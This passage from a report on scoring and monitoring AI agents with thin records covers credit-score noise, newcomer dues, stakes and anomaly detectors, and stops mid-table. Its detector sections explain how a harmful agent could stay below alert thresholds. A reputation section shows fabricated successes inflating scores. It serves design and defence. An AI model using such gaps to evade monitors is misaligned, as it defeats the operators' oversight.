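Aigner and Cain identified two ways the noisier group could lose out on average. One is risk aversion. An employer who dislikes uncertainty might subtract a penalty proportional to the remaining variance, Var(*q*) × (1 − *γ*). With the agents' prior, the average penalty after three interactions is more than eight times the penalty after 100. Scoring agents by a lower bound, or shrinking their scores for low confidence as Cairn does, similarly makes thin-record scores lower than the agents' expected performance.

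Aigner and Cain doubted that this penalty would be large in a competitive labour market. A big firm can spread the risk over many workers, and the least risk-averse employers will bid up the pay of an undervalued group. A large penalty would also give someone a reason to devise a better test. These arguments apply fairly well to a marketplace for thousands of small, refundable jobs, but much less well to a company choosing one agent to run its payroll.

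The other way is a hiring cut-off. In Aigner and Cain's extreme example, the test is perfect for one group and useless for the other, and employers hire only workers whose estimated skill is above the overall average, because average skill doesn't cover the cost of hiring. Half of the first group get jobs, but nobody in the other group does, because their estimates all equal the average.

A low threshold has the opposite effect. If the marketplace lowered its access threshold to 0.7, every newcomer would pass with a score of 0.8, while about 20% of agents with very long records would fail. A thin record therefore hurts an agent when the threshold is above the average and helps it when the threshold is below. Access thresholds for important work will often be above the average, while alarm thresholds are normally well below it, since few operators want to investigate half their agents.

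Aigner and Cain concluded that these theories probably don't explain most discrimination against workers. Their objections are weaker where a fixed threshold decides who gets work, because an undervalued agent can't qualify by charging less.

### Thin credit files

The best measurements of how thin records affect scoring come from loan applicants. Lenders use credit scores to predict who will default, and some applicants have borrowed so little that their files contain hardly any evidence.

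Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied anonymised credit reports for 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. They linked the reports to marketing data, property records and information about mortgage lenders, which let them compare applicants by estimated income and ethnicity.

Because nobody can see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the two years after applying. Among people who did get mortgages, falling behind on other debts predicted mortgage default well.

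They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a score ranks a random borrower who repaid above a random borrower who defaulted. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect score would get 1. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, so the score ranked the defaulter above the repayer 28% of the time for the thinnest files and 15% of the time for the thicker ones.

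Minority consumers were about twice as likely as other consumers to have only one or two accounts. Overall, the AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on the credit reports of 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each. The accuracy gap between groups barely changed when they used a separate model for each group or gave the groups equal weight in training. Differences in the credit files, including how thin they were, past defaults and the mix of loans, accounted for 46% to 53% of the gap. They call this "data bias", though they note that it needn't make scores too high or too low on average.

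Noise alone can also cause people with the same credit score to default at different rates depending on their group. Blattner and Nelson's simulations produced this pattern when the groups' true default risks differed, as we should expect if scores give noisy evidence too much weight. The pattern is therefore not enough to show that the score is too low for one group and too high for another.

To find out how much the noise affected lending, they modeled a lender who combines the credit score with other information and approves applicants above a threshold. The model needed the default rate of borrowers who only just got approved, which they estimated from extra loans made in poorer areas. American regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in these areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans and three default, the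 default rate for borrowers who only just got approved is 30%.

Among borrowers who were only just approved, 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of others defaulted, so lenders seem to have held both groups to about the same standard. But in Blattner and Nelson's model, the noise in minority applicants' credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that for other applicants. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants, compared with more than 50% of others. When Blattner and Nelson made the scores equally precise in the model, the approval rate for minority applicants rose by eight percentage points, which closed about half the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from applicants whom lenders had wrongly rejected because of noise.

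For low-income applicants, equal precision narrowed the gap by only 0.8 points, partly because it also revealed risky applicants whom lenders had been approving by mistake. This estimate is less certain because the examinations had a statistically weaker effect on lending to this group. The large difference between the two results suggests that the harm from noise depends heavily on who is in the group and where the threshold falls. Thin files are only one source of the noise, so they must explain less of the approval gap than noise as a whole does.

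### What carries over to software agents

As in credit scoring, scores for AI agents with thin records will probably be less accurate, and better formulas probably won't make up for the missing data. Blattner and Nelson also warn of a vicious circle, in which people who can't get credit can't build the record that would make their scores more precise. Cairn's hard filter had a similar effect on agents in simulation.

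But agents are much easier to test than people. A lender can't give an applicant trial mortgages, but a customer could give the customs agent 28 sample forms in an afternoon, instead of waiting fourteen years for it to build that record on real jobs. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), a study of security in networks of AI agents, includes a method that sets each agent's initial trust from its accuracy on warm-up questions. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a labour market in which benchmark results count towards an agent's public reputation, so an agent that nobody is hiring can still improve its score by training.

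A test is informative only if it resembles the real work and the agent behaves the same way in both. Accuracy on sample forms is good evidence that an agent can handle forms, but much weaker evidence that it won't copy the customer's files, particularly if it can tell it is being tested.

Unlike people, agents can also be exact copies of each other. If 50 copies have done two jobs each, an operator could pool their results and score each copy on all 100 jobs. This is reasonable if the copies share the same model, instructions and tools, but a change to any of these could make the earlier results misleading.

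In other respects, agents' records are worse than people's. A credit bureau collects reports from many lenders, but an agent's trust data usually stay behind when it moves to another application, according to *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). An agent with a long record in one application can therefore have none in the next. Entries in a credit file also mostly describe real loans, whereas Xiong and colleagues could find a payment history behind only 5.1% of feedback in the ERC-8004 registries, so a high evidence count there doesn't guarantee an accurate score.

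### Score accuracy for AI agents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how the error in AI agents' trust scores changes with the amount of evidence behind them, as Blattner and Nelson did for credit files. The closest work covers skill ratings and the choice of agents for tasks.

*CoArena* (2026) rates agents by pitting them against each other. If two agents play only each other *n* times, the standard error of the estimated difference in their strength, measured in log-odds, is at least 2/√*n*. After 30 evenly split contests it is 0.37, and the result is consistent with a true chance of winning from about 33% to 67% for either agent. Halving the error takes four times as many contests. Until an agent has 30 rated contests, *CoArena* withholds its fitted rating and shows a provisional value with an interval as wide as the whole scale, so a newcomer is not rated as either bad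 or average.

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, looked at agents with long records overall but thin records in particular skills. Consider an agent that has succeeded in 18 of 20 payment tasks and one of two bill-splitting tasks. Scoring bill-splitting separately gives 0.5, which is unbiased but very noisy. Pooling all 22 tasks gives 0.86, which is steadier but too high if the agent is worse at splitting bills. Their compromise counts each result from a related skill as a fraction *β* of a direct result. With *β* = 0.1, the score is

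(1 + 0.1 × 18) / (2 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.70

Researchers varied the amount of evidence per skill and measured how much worse the chosen agents were than the best ones available. Scoring each skill separately, with evidence about one skill partly informing the scores for others, beat a single overall score only when agents differed a lot, evidence per skill was sparse, and the skills were correlated. On a public benchmark of 14 real agents, the gain was small.

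Borrowing results from other skills also let attackers inflate their scores. If an agent has no results in the target skill, its score there comes entirely from other skills, and *β* cancels out of the formula. One fabricated success in an easy skill then gives a perfect score in a hard one, however small *β* is. In Xia and Wang's test, this attack raised the average loss due to choosing the wrong agent from 0 to 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. A prior worth ten interactions would have limited the attacker's score to about 0.80, although more fabricated successes would gradually raise it.

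Xia and Wang's main defence is to ignore an agent's record in related skills if it has no direct results in the target skill. An attacker can get around this by obtaining some real results in the target skill. Under this rule, even an honest agent gets no credit for related skills when it tries a new one.

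## Why do many systems make newcomers start low on purpose?

Some designers give newcomers a lower starting score than would be accurate on average, even where most newcomers are probably honest, because agents with bad records can come back pretending to be new.

### When a new name beats an old one

An agent that can register again for free has a reason to do so whenever its score falls below the newcomer score. Under the Beta model, newcomers get 0.5 and an agent with one success and two failures gets 0.4, so whitewashing would raise its score by 0.1. In a system like DynaTrust, which starts everyone at full trust, any loss of trust would be a reason to register again if new identities were free. In EigenTrust, registering again can't raise an agent's score, because newcomers start at zero, the lowest possible score.

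Whitewashing also lowers the average quality of agents that look new. Suppose 100 new agents join a marketplace each month and succeed 80% of the time, while 50 agents that succeed 30% of the time re-register. The average success rate of the whole group is (100 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.3) / 150, or about 0.63. An operator who can't tell the new agents from the returning ones should start them all at 0.63, even though the new agents deserve a higher score.

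In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) argued that newcomers may need worse treatment than an accurate score for them as a group would justify. They were writing about people on the early internet. In one of their examples, a woman invented an eating disorder to get sympathy in a support group, then turned up in other groups with new stories after members found her out. In another, someone posing as a 15-year-old girl deceived a group for parents of premature babies. The group began checking that members really were such parents, and the suspicion put off some honest newcomers.

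### Paying dues

Friedman and Resnick studied a game with many rounds. In each round, the game pairs players at random, and each player either cooperates or defects. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma:

| Your payoff | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| You defect | 2 | 0 |

Everyone can see what each name has done. After each round, a share *d* of the players leave and the same number of new ones arrive.

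If players can't change their names, a mild punishment is enough to keep everyone cooperating. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who behaved well in the last round, and defect against anyone who didn't. A player who cheats gains 1 in this round and loses 2 in the next, so cheating leaves the player worse off unless they are likely to leave first.

Free name changes break this arrangement. The cheat collects its extra 1, takes a new name and gets the friendly treatment reserved for newcomers.

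The players could instead agree that if anyone ever defects, everyone will defect from then on. In theory this also keeps everyone honest, but a single malicious player or accidental defection would end all cooperation. Distrusting newcomers only after a round in which someone defected works little better in a large market. If 10,000 players each defect by mistake once in a thousand rounds, about ten will do so in a typical round, so players would almost always distrust newcomers.

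Friedman and Resnick's solution is to impose dues on newcomers. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects with some probability *q*. Players in good standing cooperate in all other pairings.

How large must *q* be? Consider an established player who cheats and returns under a new name. If it is still in the game next round, it meets an established player with probability 1 − *d* and loses 2*q* on average. With probability *d* it meets another newcomer and loses *q*, because under its old name it could have collected dues itself. The expected loss is therefore (1 − *d*) × (2 − *d*) × *q*. For this to cancel the gain of 1 from cheating,

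*q* = 1 / ((1 − *d*)(2 − *d*))

in a large market where mistakes are rare. If 10% of players leave each round, *q* is 0.58. A newcomer then expects to earn −0.05 in its first round, while an established player expects 1.06.

Each time an established player collects dues, the newcomer loses 2 and the established player gains 1, a net loss of 1. As a share of what full cooperation would produce, the whole market loses *d* / (2 − *d*), where *d* is the share of players who leave each round. The loss therefore rises with the number of newcomers, from 0.5% when 1% of players leave each round to 5% when 10% leave and 11% when 20% leave.

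Friedman and Resnick also proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large market with occasional mistakes, as long as fewer than 30% of players leave each round. They first showed that established players must, on average, do better than newcomers by enough to make cheating and returning as a newcomer unprofitable. They then showed that the most efficient way to create that gap is for established players to take something from newcomers, because at least one side gains. Small trial jobs are less efficient if nobody benefits from keeping them small.

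Nobody in this arrangement changes names on purpose, because they would gain nothing by it. Apart from a few players who made mistakes, everyone who looks new is new and intends to cooperate. Established players know this but still defect against newcomers, because cheats would return under new names if newcomers were trusted immediately. A system that works this way scores newcomers too low on average, and correcting the scores would remove the deterrent to cheating.

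Dues can take many forms. Friedman and Resnick cite online traders of *Magic* cards, who expected the person without a reputation to send a card first and hope to get one back. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, but shipped to established buyers immediately.

### Entry fees

A marketplace could instead charge for each new name and trust everyone who pays. The fee only transfers money, so it needn't waste anything. But the same fee can be trivial for one person and unaffordable for another.

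Friedman and Resnick give an example in which players stay for ten rounds on average, and wealthy players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. A player gains 1 by cheating once. An entry fee must be at least 100 to deter a wealthy player from cheating, but a poor player expects to earn only about 10 in total. So any fee large enough to deter wealthy players from cheating also keeps out every poor player, honest or not.

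The same problem would arise among AI agents. A $500 registration fee would be trivial for a fraud ring that steals $50,000 at a time, but the customs agent with two jobs a year might never earn it back.

### When a good record becomes a temptation

In Friedman and Resnick's game, established players all have the same amount to gain from cheating. In a real market, customers trust an agent with larger jobs as its reputation improves, so it can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this for markets where AI agents can change identities.

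The model describes an agent's record by two numbers between 0 and 1. The reputation level *F* measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity *M* measures how much recent evidence is behind them, much like an evidence count. A function *v*(*F*, *M*) gives the amount of business that customers bring. It is zero if either number is zero, and a better score attracts more business when a longer record supports it. In their simulations, Gatta and colleagues used

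*v*(*F*, *M*) = √(*F* × *M*)

An agent with a perfect score but a maturity of only 0.01 gets a tenth of the business it would get with a full record.

In each round, the agent can work honestly or steal. If it works honestly, it earns a fee *f* per unit of business, minus what it spends on quality, and good work raises *F*. If it steals, it takes a share *θ* of the business, then pays a restart cost *K* and begins again with hardly any reputation.

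The decision depends on how much the agent values future income. Let each round's income be worth a fraction *w* of the previous round's. In the simple case where reputations barely change from round to round, an agent that stays honest forever earns

*f* × *v* / (1 − *w*)

and an agent that cashes in gets

*θ* × *v* − *K* + the small value of starting over.

In most of their simulations, Gatta and colleagues let an honest agent keep 6% of the business as fees and a cheat steal 70%. The restart cost was 0.05, and a new identity started with *v* = 0.01. The table applies the two formulas to these figures with *w* = 0.9. It also shows the results when the agent must deposit a stake worth 10% of its business and loses it for cheating. Holding the stake costs the agent 3% of its value per round.

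| Business *v* | Honest, no stake | Cash in, no stake | Honest, 10% stake | Cash in, 10% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.114 | 0.075 |
| 0.4 | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.228 | 0.195 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.305 | 0.285 | 0.255 |
| 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.655 | 0.570 | 0.555 |

Without a stake, agents stay honest while *v* is below about 0.45 and cheat above it. The busiest agents have the most to lose, but they can steal more than they would lose. A low starting score doesn't prevent this, even though a new identity in this example is worth almost nothing.

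More patient agents behave better. In this simple case, temptation grows with reputation only if *θ* is greater than *f* / (1 − *w*). With *w* = 0.9, this threshold is 0.6, which is below 0.7. With *w* = 0.95, it is 1.2, and no agent gains by cheating at any level of business. The simple rule became less accurate as Gatta and colleagues let reputations change faster. When reputations changed quickly, temptation rose with reputation for some agents and fell for others.

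They also worked out how much effort an agent would put into its work if it always stayed honest. A newcomer would put in less than an agent with a longer record, because a better score brings in less business when the record behind it is shorter. If real agents or their operators respond the same way, treating newcomers with suspicion could lead some of them to do worse work.

### Stakes and the cost to honest agents

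In the example, the 10% stake makes honesty the better choice for every agent. The stake costs honest agents 5% of their fee income (0.003 out of 0.06 per unit of business). Gatta and colleagues also found that a larger stake reduces honest agents' effort, because extra business is worth less to them. The researchers recommend setting the stake no higher than necessary to prevent cheating.

If a stake is expensive enough to hold, it can increase the temptation to cheat by reducing the value of honest work more than the value of stealing. In the simple case, though, a larger stake never made an honest agent cheat, because Gatta and colleagues assumed that honest work stays profitable.

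A stake that grows with an agent's business is much easier on newcomers than a fixed fee. Without a stake, the restart cost would have to rise from 0.05 to about 0.105 to keep the busiest agent honest. An entry fee of that size would equal about 175 rounds of an honest newcomer's starting fee income. With the 10% stake, a newcomer deposits 0.001, less than two rounds of fee income, and gets it back if it behaves well.

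But somebody has to decide who forfeits a stake. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees to deposits partly because a fee doesn't need a central authority to judge misconduct. Such an authority may also judge wrongly. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace where language models wrote product listings and the platform saw only customers' complaints. Some satisfied customers complained by mistake, so a flat penalty strong enough to deter liars also hurt honest sellers. They solved this by ignoring complaints up to a rate of about 7.5% and penalising only the excess.

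This works much better for sellers with long records. Suppose that 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake. An honest seller with 1,000 sales will almost never have a complaint rate above 7.5%. A seller with three sales exceeds that rate after a single complaint, so applying the rule to such short records would penalize 14% of honest newcomers (1 − 0.95³).

### Why honest newcomers have to pay too

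A platform that can't recognise a cheat returning under a new name can't penalise the cheat alone. Any penalty it puts on new names falls equally on cheats and honest newcomers. It can't exempt the honest newcomers, because cheats could claim the exemption too.

Suppose the marketplace that requires eight successful trial jobs before giving an agent important work pays $5 less for each trial job than for a normal one. Re-registering then costs a cheat $40, so the trial period deters thefts of less than $40. If important jobs give agents a chance to steal $500, the trial period would have to cost $500 to deter theft by itself. If 95 of every 100 newcomers are honest, the honest ones pay 95% of the total cost.

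The right penalty therefore depends on how much an agent could steal, and very little on how good the typical newcomer is. For an agent that controls a company's bank account, the penalty would need to be so large that few honest newcomers could get past it.

The penalty also has to be hard to avoid. On ERC-8004, where a fake record typically costs a few cents or less, a low starting score delays an honest agent much longer than a dishonest one.

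### What it costs to have no record

No one seems to have measured what honest AI agents lose by starting low, but researchers have run good experiments on people. For *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) hired 952 randomly selected workers on an online marketplace to see whether one job and a public rating would help them find more work.

The marketplace was oDesk, where employers hired freelancers to work remotely. Pallais advertised data-entry jobs of up to ten hours, and 3,767 workers applied at $3 an hour or less. She gave each worker she hired a rating from one to five, based on speed, accuracy and other objective measures. Half of them could receive a detailed public comment if they did well, while the rest could receive only a bland one. She then compared the hired workers with the 2,815 applicants she hadn't hired.

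Among applicants with no previous oDesk jobs, 30% of those she hired and gave at most a bland comment found work in the next two months, compared with 12% of those she didn't hire. The hired group also earned more on average, about $27 compared with $10, not counting the experimental job. For workers who already had a record, an extra job with a bland comment made no significant difference.

The rating seems to have mattered more than the practice. During the week when employers could see that a worker had been hired but couldn't yet see the rating, the hired workers were no more likely than the others to get further jobs. They did better as soon as the ratings appeared. Ten hours of typing is also unlikely to have taught them much.

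According to Pallais, employers try out too few novices because a trial takes the employer's time, while the information it produces mostly benefits the worker. The rating is public, so other employers can hire the worker if the rating is good. Workers couldn't make up the difference by paying to be hired, since oDesk didn't allow negative wages. This explanation doesn't involve whitewashing. The experiment shows how much workers lose by lacking a record, but not how much of that loss came from deliberate distrust.

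An AI agent's operator has more options than an oDesk worker. The operator could offer the agent's first ten jobs for free, or even pay customers to try it. But customers can take a low price as a sign of low quality. *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025) found that few new freelancers cut their wages to get started, partly because they believed employers would see low wages that way.

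*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006), a controlled experiment, found a much smaller disadvantage. One of its co-authors, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards with a feedback score above 2,000. He opened seven new accounts and prepared matched pairs of postcard lots. One randomly chosen lot in each pair was sold under his own name and the other under a new account. He gave buyers the same service either way, so the main difference was the reputation they could see.

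Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established account, or about $1.23 on a typical $15 lot. The established account sold 63% of its lots, and the new accounts sold 56%. These differences are fairly uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the price gap ran from about −1% to 19%. Some of the gap may also have come from Swanson's previous customers, who made up a larger share of the bidding on his established account.

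Whether a $1.23 discount discourages whitewashing depends on how much a seller gains by cheating before it starts again under a new name. A seller who takes $15 and sends nothing gains at most about $15, and would lose that after about 12 sales at the lower price. The discount may well last that long, because Resnick and colleagues found no sign of it shrinking as new accounts collected up to 17 positive ratings each. But a seller who cheats 50 buyers before the first complaint appears would need about 600 discounted sales to lose what it gained.

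A second experiment compared new accounts with and without one or two negative ratings. Across 35 pairs, the accounts with only positive ratings sold 46% of their lots, and those with negative ratings sold 40%. The difference was well within what chance could produce, and the negative ratings had no clear effect on prices either. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers saw only the overall score, which barely differed, and never opened the comments. If so, buyers were penalizing newcomers for being new while overlooking evidence that some of them were bad sellers.

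The two experiments give different impressions because they measured different things. An eBay buyer who doubts a seller can bid a dollar less and still buy the postcards, but an oDesk employer with 50 applicants usually hires one and ignores the rest. Marketplaces that rank AI agents or filter them by score are more like oDesk, so an honest agent without a record may lose most of its potential work, not just a little on the price.

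### Tying an agent to its owner

Much of the case for penalising newcomers disappears if agents can't escape their records. In Friedman and Resnick's game, players who can't change their names can cooperate fully, apart from mistakes, without penalising newcomers. For AI agents, the fixed name could be the owner's. Gatta and colleagues note that an identified owner can face lawsuits, broken contracts and exclusion from the platform, which still matter after the agent's identity is gone. A platform that knows the owner can start a new agent at the average for honest newcomers and still have a way to punish misconduct.

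Knowing which company owns an agent doesn't give the platform any evidence about the agent's skill. A new bookkeeping agent from a well-known company may still be bad at bookkeeping, so its score will be just as noisy. Companies can be new too. If anyone can set one up cheaply, a cheat can switch companies instead of agents, and the platform will have to be suspicious of new companies.

Privacy is a more serious objection. *Magic* traders may not mind using their real names, but Friedman and Resnick point out that support forums for people with AIDS depend on anonymity. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* describes real names online as an index to huge, permanent collections of personal information. Those collections could include an agent's record. If everyone can see who owns an agent that books appointments at an addiction clinic, the agent's reviews reveal something about the owner's health.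 Véliz's *Online Masquerade* describes a similar tension in wanting harmful speech to have consequences for the speaker but valuable speech to have none.

Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to hold people accountable without revealing their names. An intermediary gives each person at most one special identifier per community, and cryptography prevents the intermediary from learning which one. In their analogy, Alice writes her new identifier on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that Alice hasn't had an identifier before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet inside, so Alice now has a signed identifier that the intermediary hasn't seen.

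Alice can never get a second identifier for that community, so her bad behaviour there will stay on her record. The method still depends on reliable proof of who Alice is, and a cheat could pay other people to apply for identifiers it can use. The intermediary might also guess which identifier is Alice's if she uses it immediately. Someone also has to decide how large a community is. A single identifier for every marketplace strongly discourages cheating, but it lets anyone connect everything Alice's agents do. If Alice runs 50 agents in one marketplace, they would all have to share one record.

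Identifiers of this kind also exclude agents without a recognised owner. In Friedman and Resnick's version, players always defect against anyone who lacks an identifier, so everybody gets one. This rule is harsh on an agent run by a loose group of volunteers, or by someone whose documents the intermediary doesn't accept. A marketplace could instead admit such agents if they pay dues or deposit a stake.

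Even then, their position would get worse as other owners identified themselves. Suppose 100 honest newcomers and 10 cheats arrive each month, so 9% of newcomers are cheats. If 90 of the honest ones prove who owns them, 10 honest agents and 10 cheats remain unidentified. Those 10 honest agents have done nothing different, but the chance that an unidentified agent is a cheat has risen from 9% to 50%.

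## How do anomaly detectors treat an agent that has no baseline?

A company can't ignore an unfamiliar agent on its own network as easily as a customer can hire a different one, because the agent may already have access to payroll data or customer files. The company's security team usually monitors the agent with an anomaly detector, but a new or rarely used agent has little or no baseline.

A detector can take its baseline from the agent's own past, from a group of similar agents, or from all the agents on the network.

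### The agent's own history

Consider a rule that flags any week in which an agent signs in at least three times as often as usual. An honest agent averages one sign-in a week. If its sign-ins come independently and at a steady rate, the number in a week follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of three or more is

1 − *e*⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2) = 0.080

where the terms in brackets stand for zero, one and two sign-ins. The rule therefore flags this agent in 8% of weeks, although nothing about it has changed. An agent that averages 100 sign-ins a week would have to reach 300, which practically never happens by chance.

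| Usual sign-ins per week | Sign-ins needed for a flag | Chance of a false alarm in a week | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (two a year) | 1 | 3.8% | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 8.0% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 300 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The top row could describe the customs specialist, if it signs in once per job. The specialist gets fewer false alarms than the weekly agent, but the rule flags it every time it works, because a single sign-in is 26 times its weekly average.

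The same rule is very lenient with busy agents. Someone who hijacked the agent with 100 sign-ins a week could add 199 more in a typical week without setting off the alarm, compared with only one more for the weekly agent.

A better rule would flag counts that are improbable for each agent. To keep false alarms below 0.1% of weeks, it would flag the weekly agent at six sign-ins and the busy agent at 133. The weekly agent would therefore have to reach six times its usual rate before the rule flagged it, while the busy one would have to rise by only a third.

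These figures also assume that the detector knows each agent's true average. In practice it has to estimate the average from a learning period, and a quiet agent produces little data. If the detector applies the three-times rule after watching the weekly agent for one week, there is a 37% chance that it saw no sign-ins, in which case its estimated average is zero and any later sign-in sets off the alarm. Averaged over all possible learning weeks, the false alarm rate is 26%. It falls to 13% with a four-week learning period and to about 5% with a year-long one. The year-long figure is below the 8% rate for a known average because nearly half the time the estimate is slightly too high, and the agent then needs four sign-ins to set off the alarm instead of three. A one-week learning period is enough for the busy agent.

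Real agents often work in bursts, which makes the problem worse. The payroll agent that signs in 400 times on one afternoon a year would trigger any of these rules.

### A group of similar agents

A company with 200 bookkeeping agents could compare a new one with the other 199. The group then supplies a prior, much as the average newcomer did for reputation scores. Suppose bookkeeping agents average 10 sign-ins a week, and the detector gives this as much weight as four weeks of the agent's own history. After *n* weeks and *s* sign-ins, its estimate of the agent's usual rate is

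(40 + *s*) / (4 + *n*)

A new agent starts with an estimate of 10 sign-ins a week. If it signs in once a week, the estimate falls to 5.5 after four weeks and 1.9 after 36. Under the three-times rule, it would set off the alarm at 30 sign-ins in its first week and at six a week after 36 weeks, so false alarms almost disappear. However, a harmful new agent could sign in 29 times in its first week without being flagged. A legitimate one that needs 40 sign-ins a week would be flagged immediately because it signs in more than its peers.

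*Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (2022) develops a more elaborate version for human users. It groups users by their sign-in patterns, then models each hour's sign-ins with a Poisson distribution that allows for daily and seasonal variation. But a new account has no sign-in pattern yet, so it can't be grouped this way. An operator could instead group agents by their declared job or owner, which it knows on the first day.

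The customs specialist would still be hard to match with similar agents. If no other agent checks paperwork for live reptiles, the detector has to compare the specialist with general office agents, and the specialist's ordinary work may look unusual next to theirs.

### All the agents on the network

Local outlier factor and isolation forest treat each agent as a point, whose coordinates might be its weekly sign-ins and the number of files it opens, and flag points that lie far from most of the others. *Protection of an information system by artificial intelligence* (2018) lists both among the methods that security products use to model normal behaviour.

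Local outlier factor compares how crowded an agent's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. For agent *A*, the method finds the *k* nearest agents. It measures the distance from *A* to each neighbour *B*, but replaces it with the distance from *B* to *B*'s own *k*th-nearest neighbour if that is larger. The density around *A* is 1 divided by the average of these distances, and

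local outlier factor of *A* = average density around *A*'s neighbours / density around *A*

A value near 1 means that *A* is in as crowded a place as its neighbours, while a much larger value means that *A* is isolated.

Isolation forest repeatedly picks a random coordinate and cuts the data at a random value, until every agent is on its own. Agents far from the others need fewer cuts. If *h* is the average number of cuts over many repetitions, the score is

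2^(−*h*/*c*)

where *c* is the number of cuts expected for a data set of that size. An agent with *h* equal to *c* scores 0.5, and one that a few cuts can isolate scores closer to 1.

Isolation forest and local outlier factor don't require an agent to have its own baseline, but their results depend heavily on how active the other agents are. Suppose three honest agents sign in one, two and three times a week, while fifty others are spread evenly between 90 and 110. Isolation forest separates each quiet agent after about three cuts, compared with an expected 7.1, and gives it a score of about 0.75. Local outlier factor compares each agent with its *k* nearest neighbours. If *k* is 2, it treats the three quiet agents as normal because they are each other's neighbours. If *k* is 5, some of their neighbours must come from the busy group, and all three look like extreme outliers. In the ERC-8004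 registries, where four out of five agents have no ratings, an agent with no activity would look normal and the busy ones would stand out.

Using percentages instead of counts brings back the noise that affects raw success rates. If 5% of every agent's sign-ins fail for innocent reasons, an agent with only two sign-ins has about a 10% chance of at least one failure. That one ordinary mistake would put its failure rate at 50%, and the detector would flag it.

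### False alarms in a simulated company

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared several detectors in a simulated technology company with 200 people, 343 devices and 23 software services. The company produced about 415,000 log entries a day, and Canale hid 26 types of attack among them. Every detector had 12 hours to learn what was normal. Because analysts can investigate only a limited number of alerts, Canale also measured how many attacks each detector would find if limited to ten false alarms a day.

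| Detector | False alarms per day | Attacks found | Attacks found with at most ten false alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines from each account's or device's history | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Isolation forest | 270 | 36% | 3% |
| Rules tuned by learning harmless exceptions | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Tuned rules with weak signals added together | 11 | 63% | 63% |

Baselines and isolation forest were therefore nearly useless on their own for a team with limited time. The tuned rules did much better because the system recorded which rules each account triggered through harmless work during the 12-hour learning period, then suppressed those alerts. An account that did nothing in that period would have had no alerts suppressed.

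The detector in the last row keeps a running risk for each account. A signal of weight *w* changes the risk *r* to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*), and the risk halves every six hours. The detector raises an alert when two or more signals bring the risk to 0.7. Three signals of weight 0.4 in quick succession trigger an alert because they bring the risk to 0.78. If the same signals come once a day, the risk never exceeds 0.42. This spares honest agents that occasionally do something odd, but a harmful agent could also do something mildly suspicious every day without triggering an alert.

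The simulation probably had few very quiet accounts. Canale measured how unevenly activity was spread, on a scale where 0 means everyone is equally active. The simulated company scored 0.05, compared with 0.25 to 0.70 in the reference data. The ranking of detectors held when Canale made people's activity more varied, but the totals in the table don't separate quiet accounts from busy ones.

The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a report on detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, mostly favoured comparing behaviour with a baseline. The report acknowledges that this approach has a mixed record in cybersecurity, and that hand-written descriptions of known attacks have historically worked better. Such descriptions don't require a baseline, so they work on an agent's first day, but they need careful tuning. In Canale's simulation, 29 untuned descriptions found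 73% of attacks and raised 4,640 false alarms a day.

### Learning periods in Microsoft Entra

One way to avoid false alarms about a newcomer is to keep the detector off until it has learned the newcomer's habits. Microsoft Entra does this for human users with a detection that looks for sign-ins with unfamiliar properties, such as a new location, device or browser. The detection is off while the system learns a new user's habits, which takes at least five days and longer if the user produces too little data. A user can also return to learning mode after a long period of inactivity.

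Another detection, for atypical travel, compares the places a user signs in from. Its learning period ends after 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. A user who logs in five times a day reaches 10 logins in two days, while one who logs in once a month reaches the 14-day limit with one login on file, or none. The learning period therefore ends with little data on quiet users, whereas the unfamiliar sign-in detection waits until it has enough.

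A detector that waits for a baseline can miss an attack. If an attacker takes over an account that its owner hasn't used for a year, the unfamiliar sign-in detection may be off when the attacker signs in. Other detections, such as those for leaked passwords and known malicious addresses, could still catch the intrusion.

These rules apply to people, and Microsoft uses different ones for software. The identities that ordinary applications use to sign in have a learning period of 2 to 60 days. AI agents have their own detections, which Microsoft listed as follows in May 2026.

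| Detection for AI agents | What sets it off | Needs the agent's history? |
|---|---|---|
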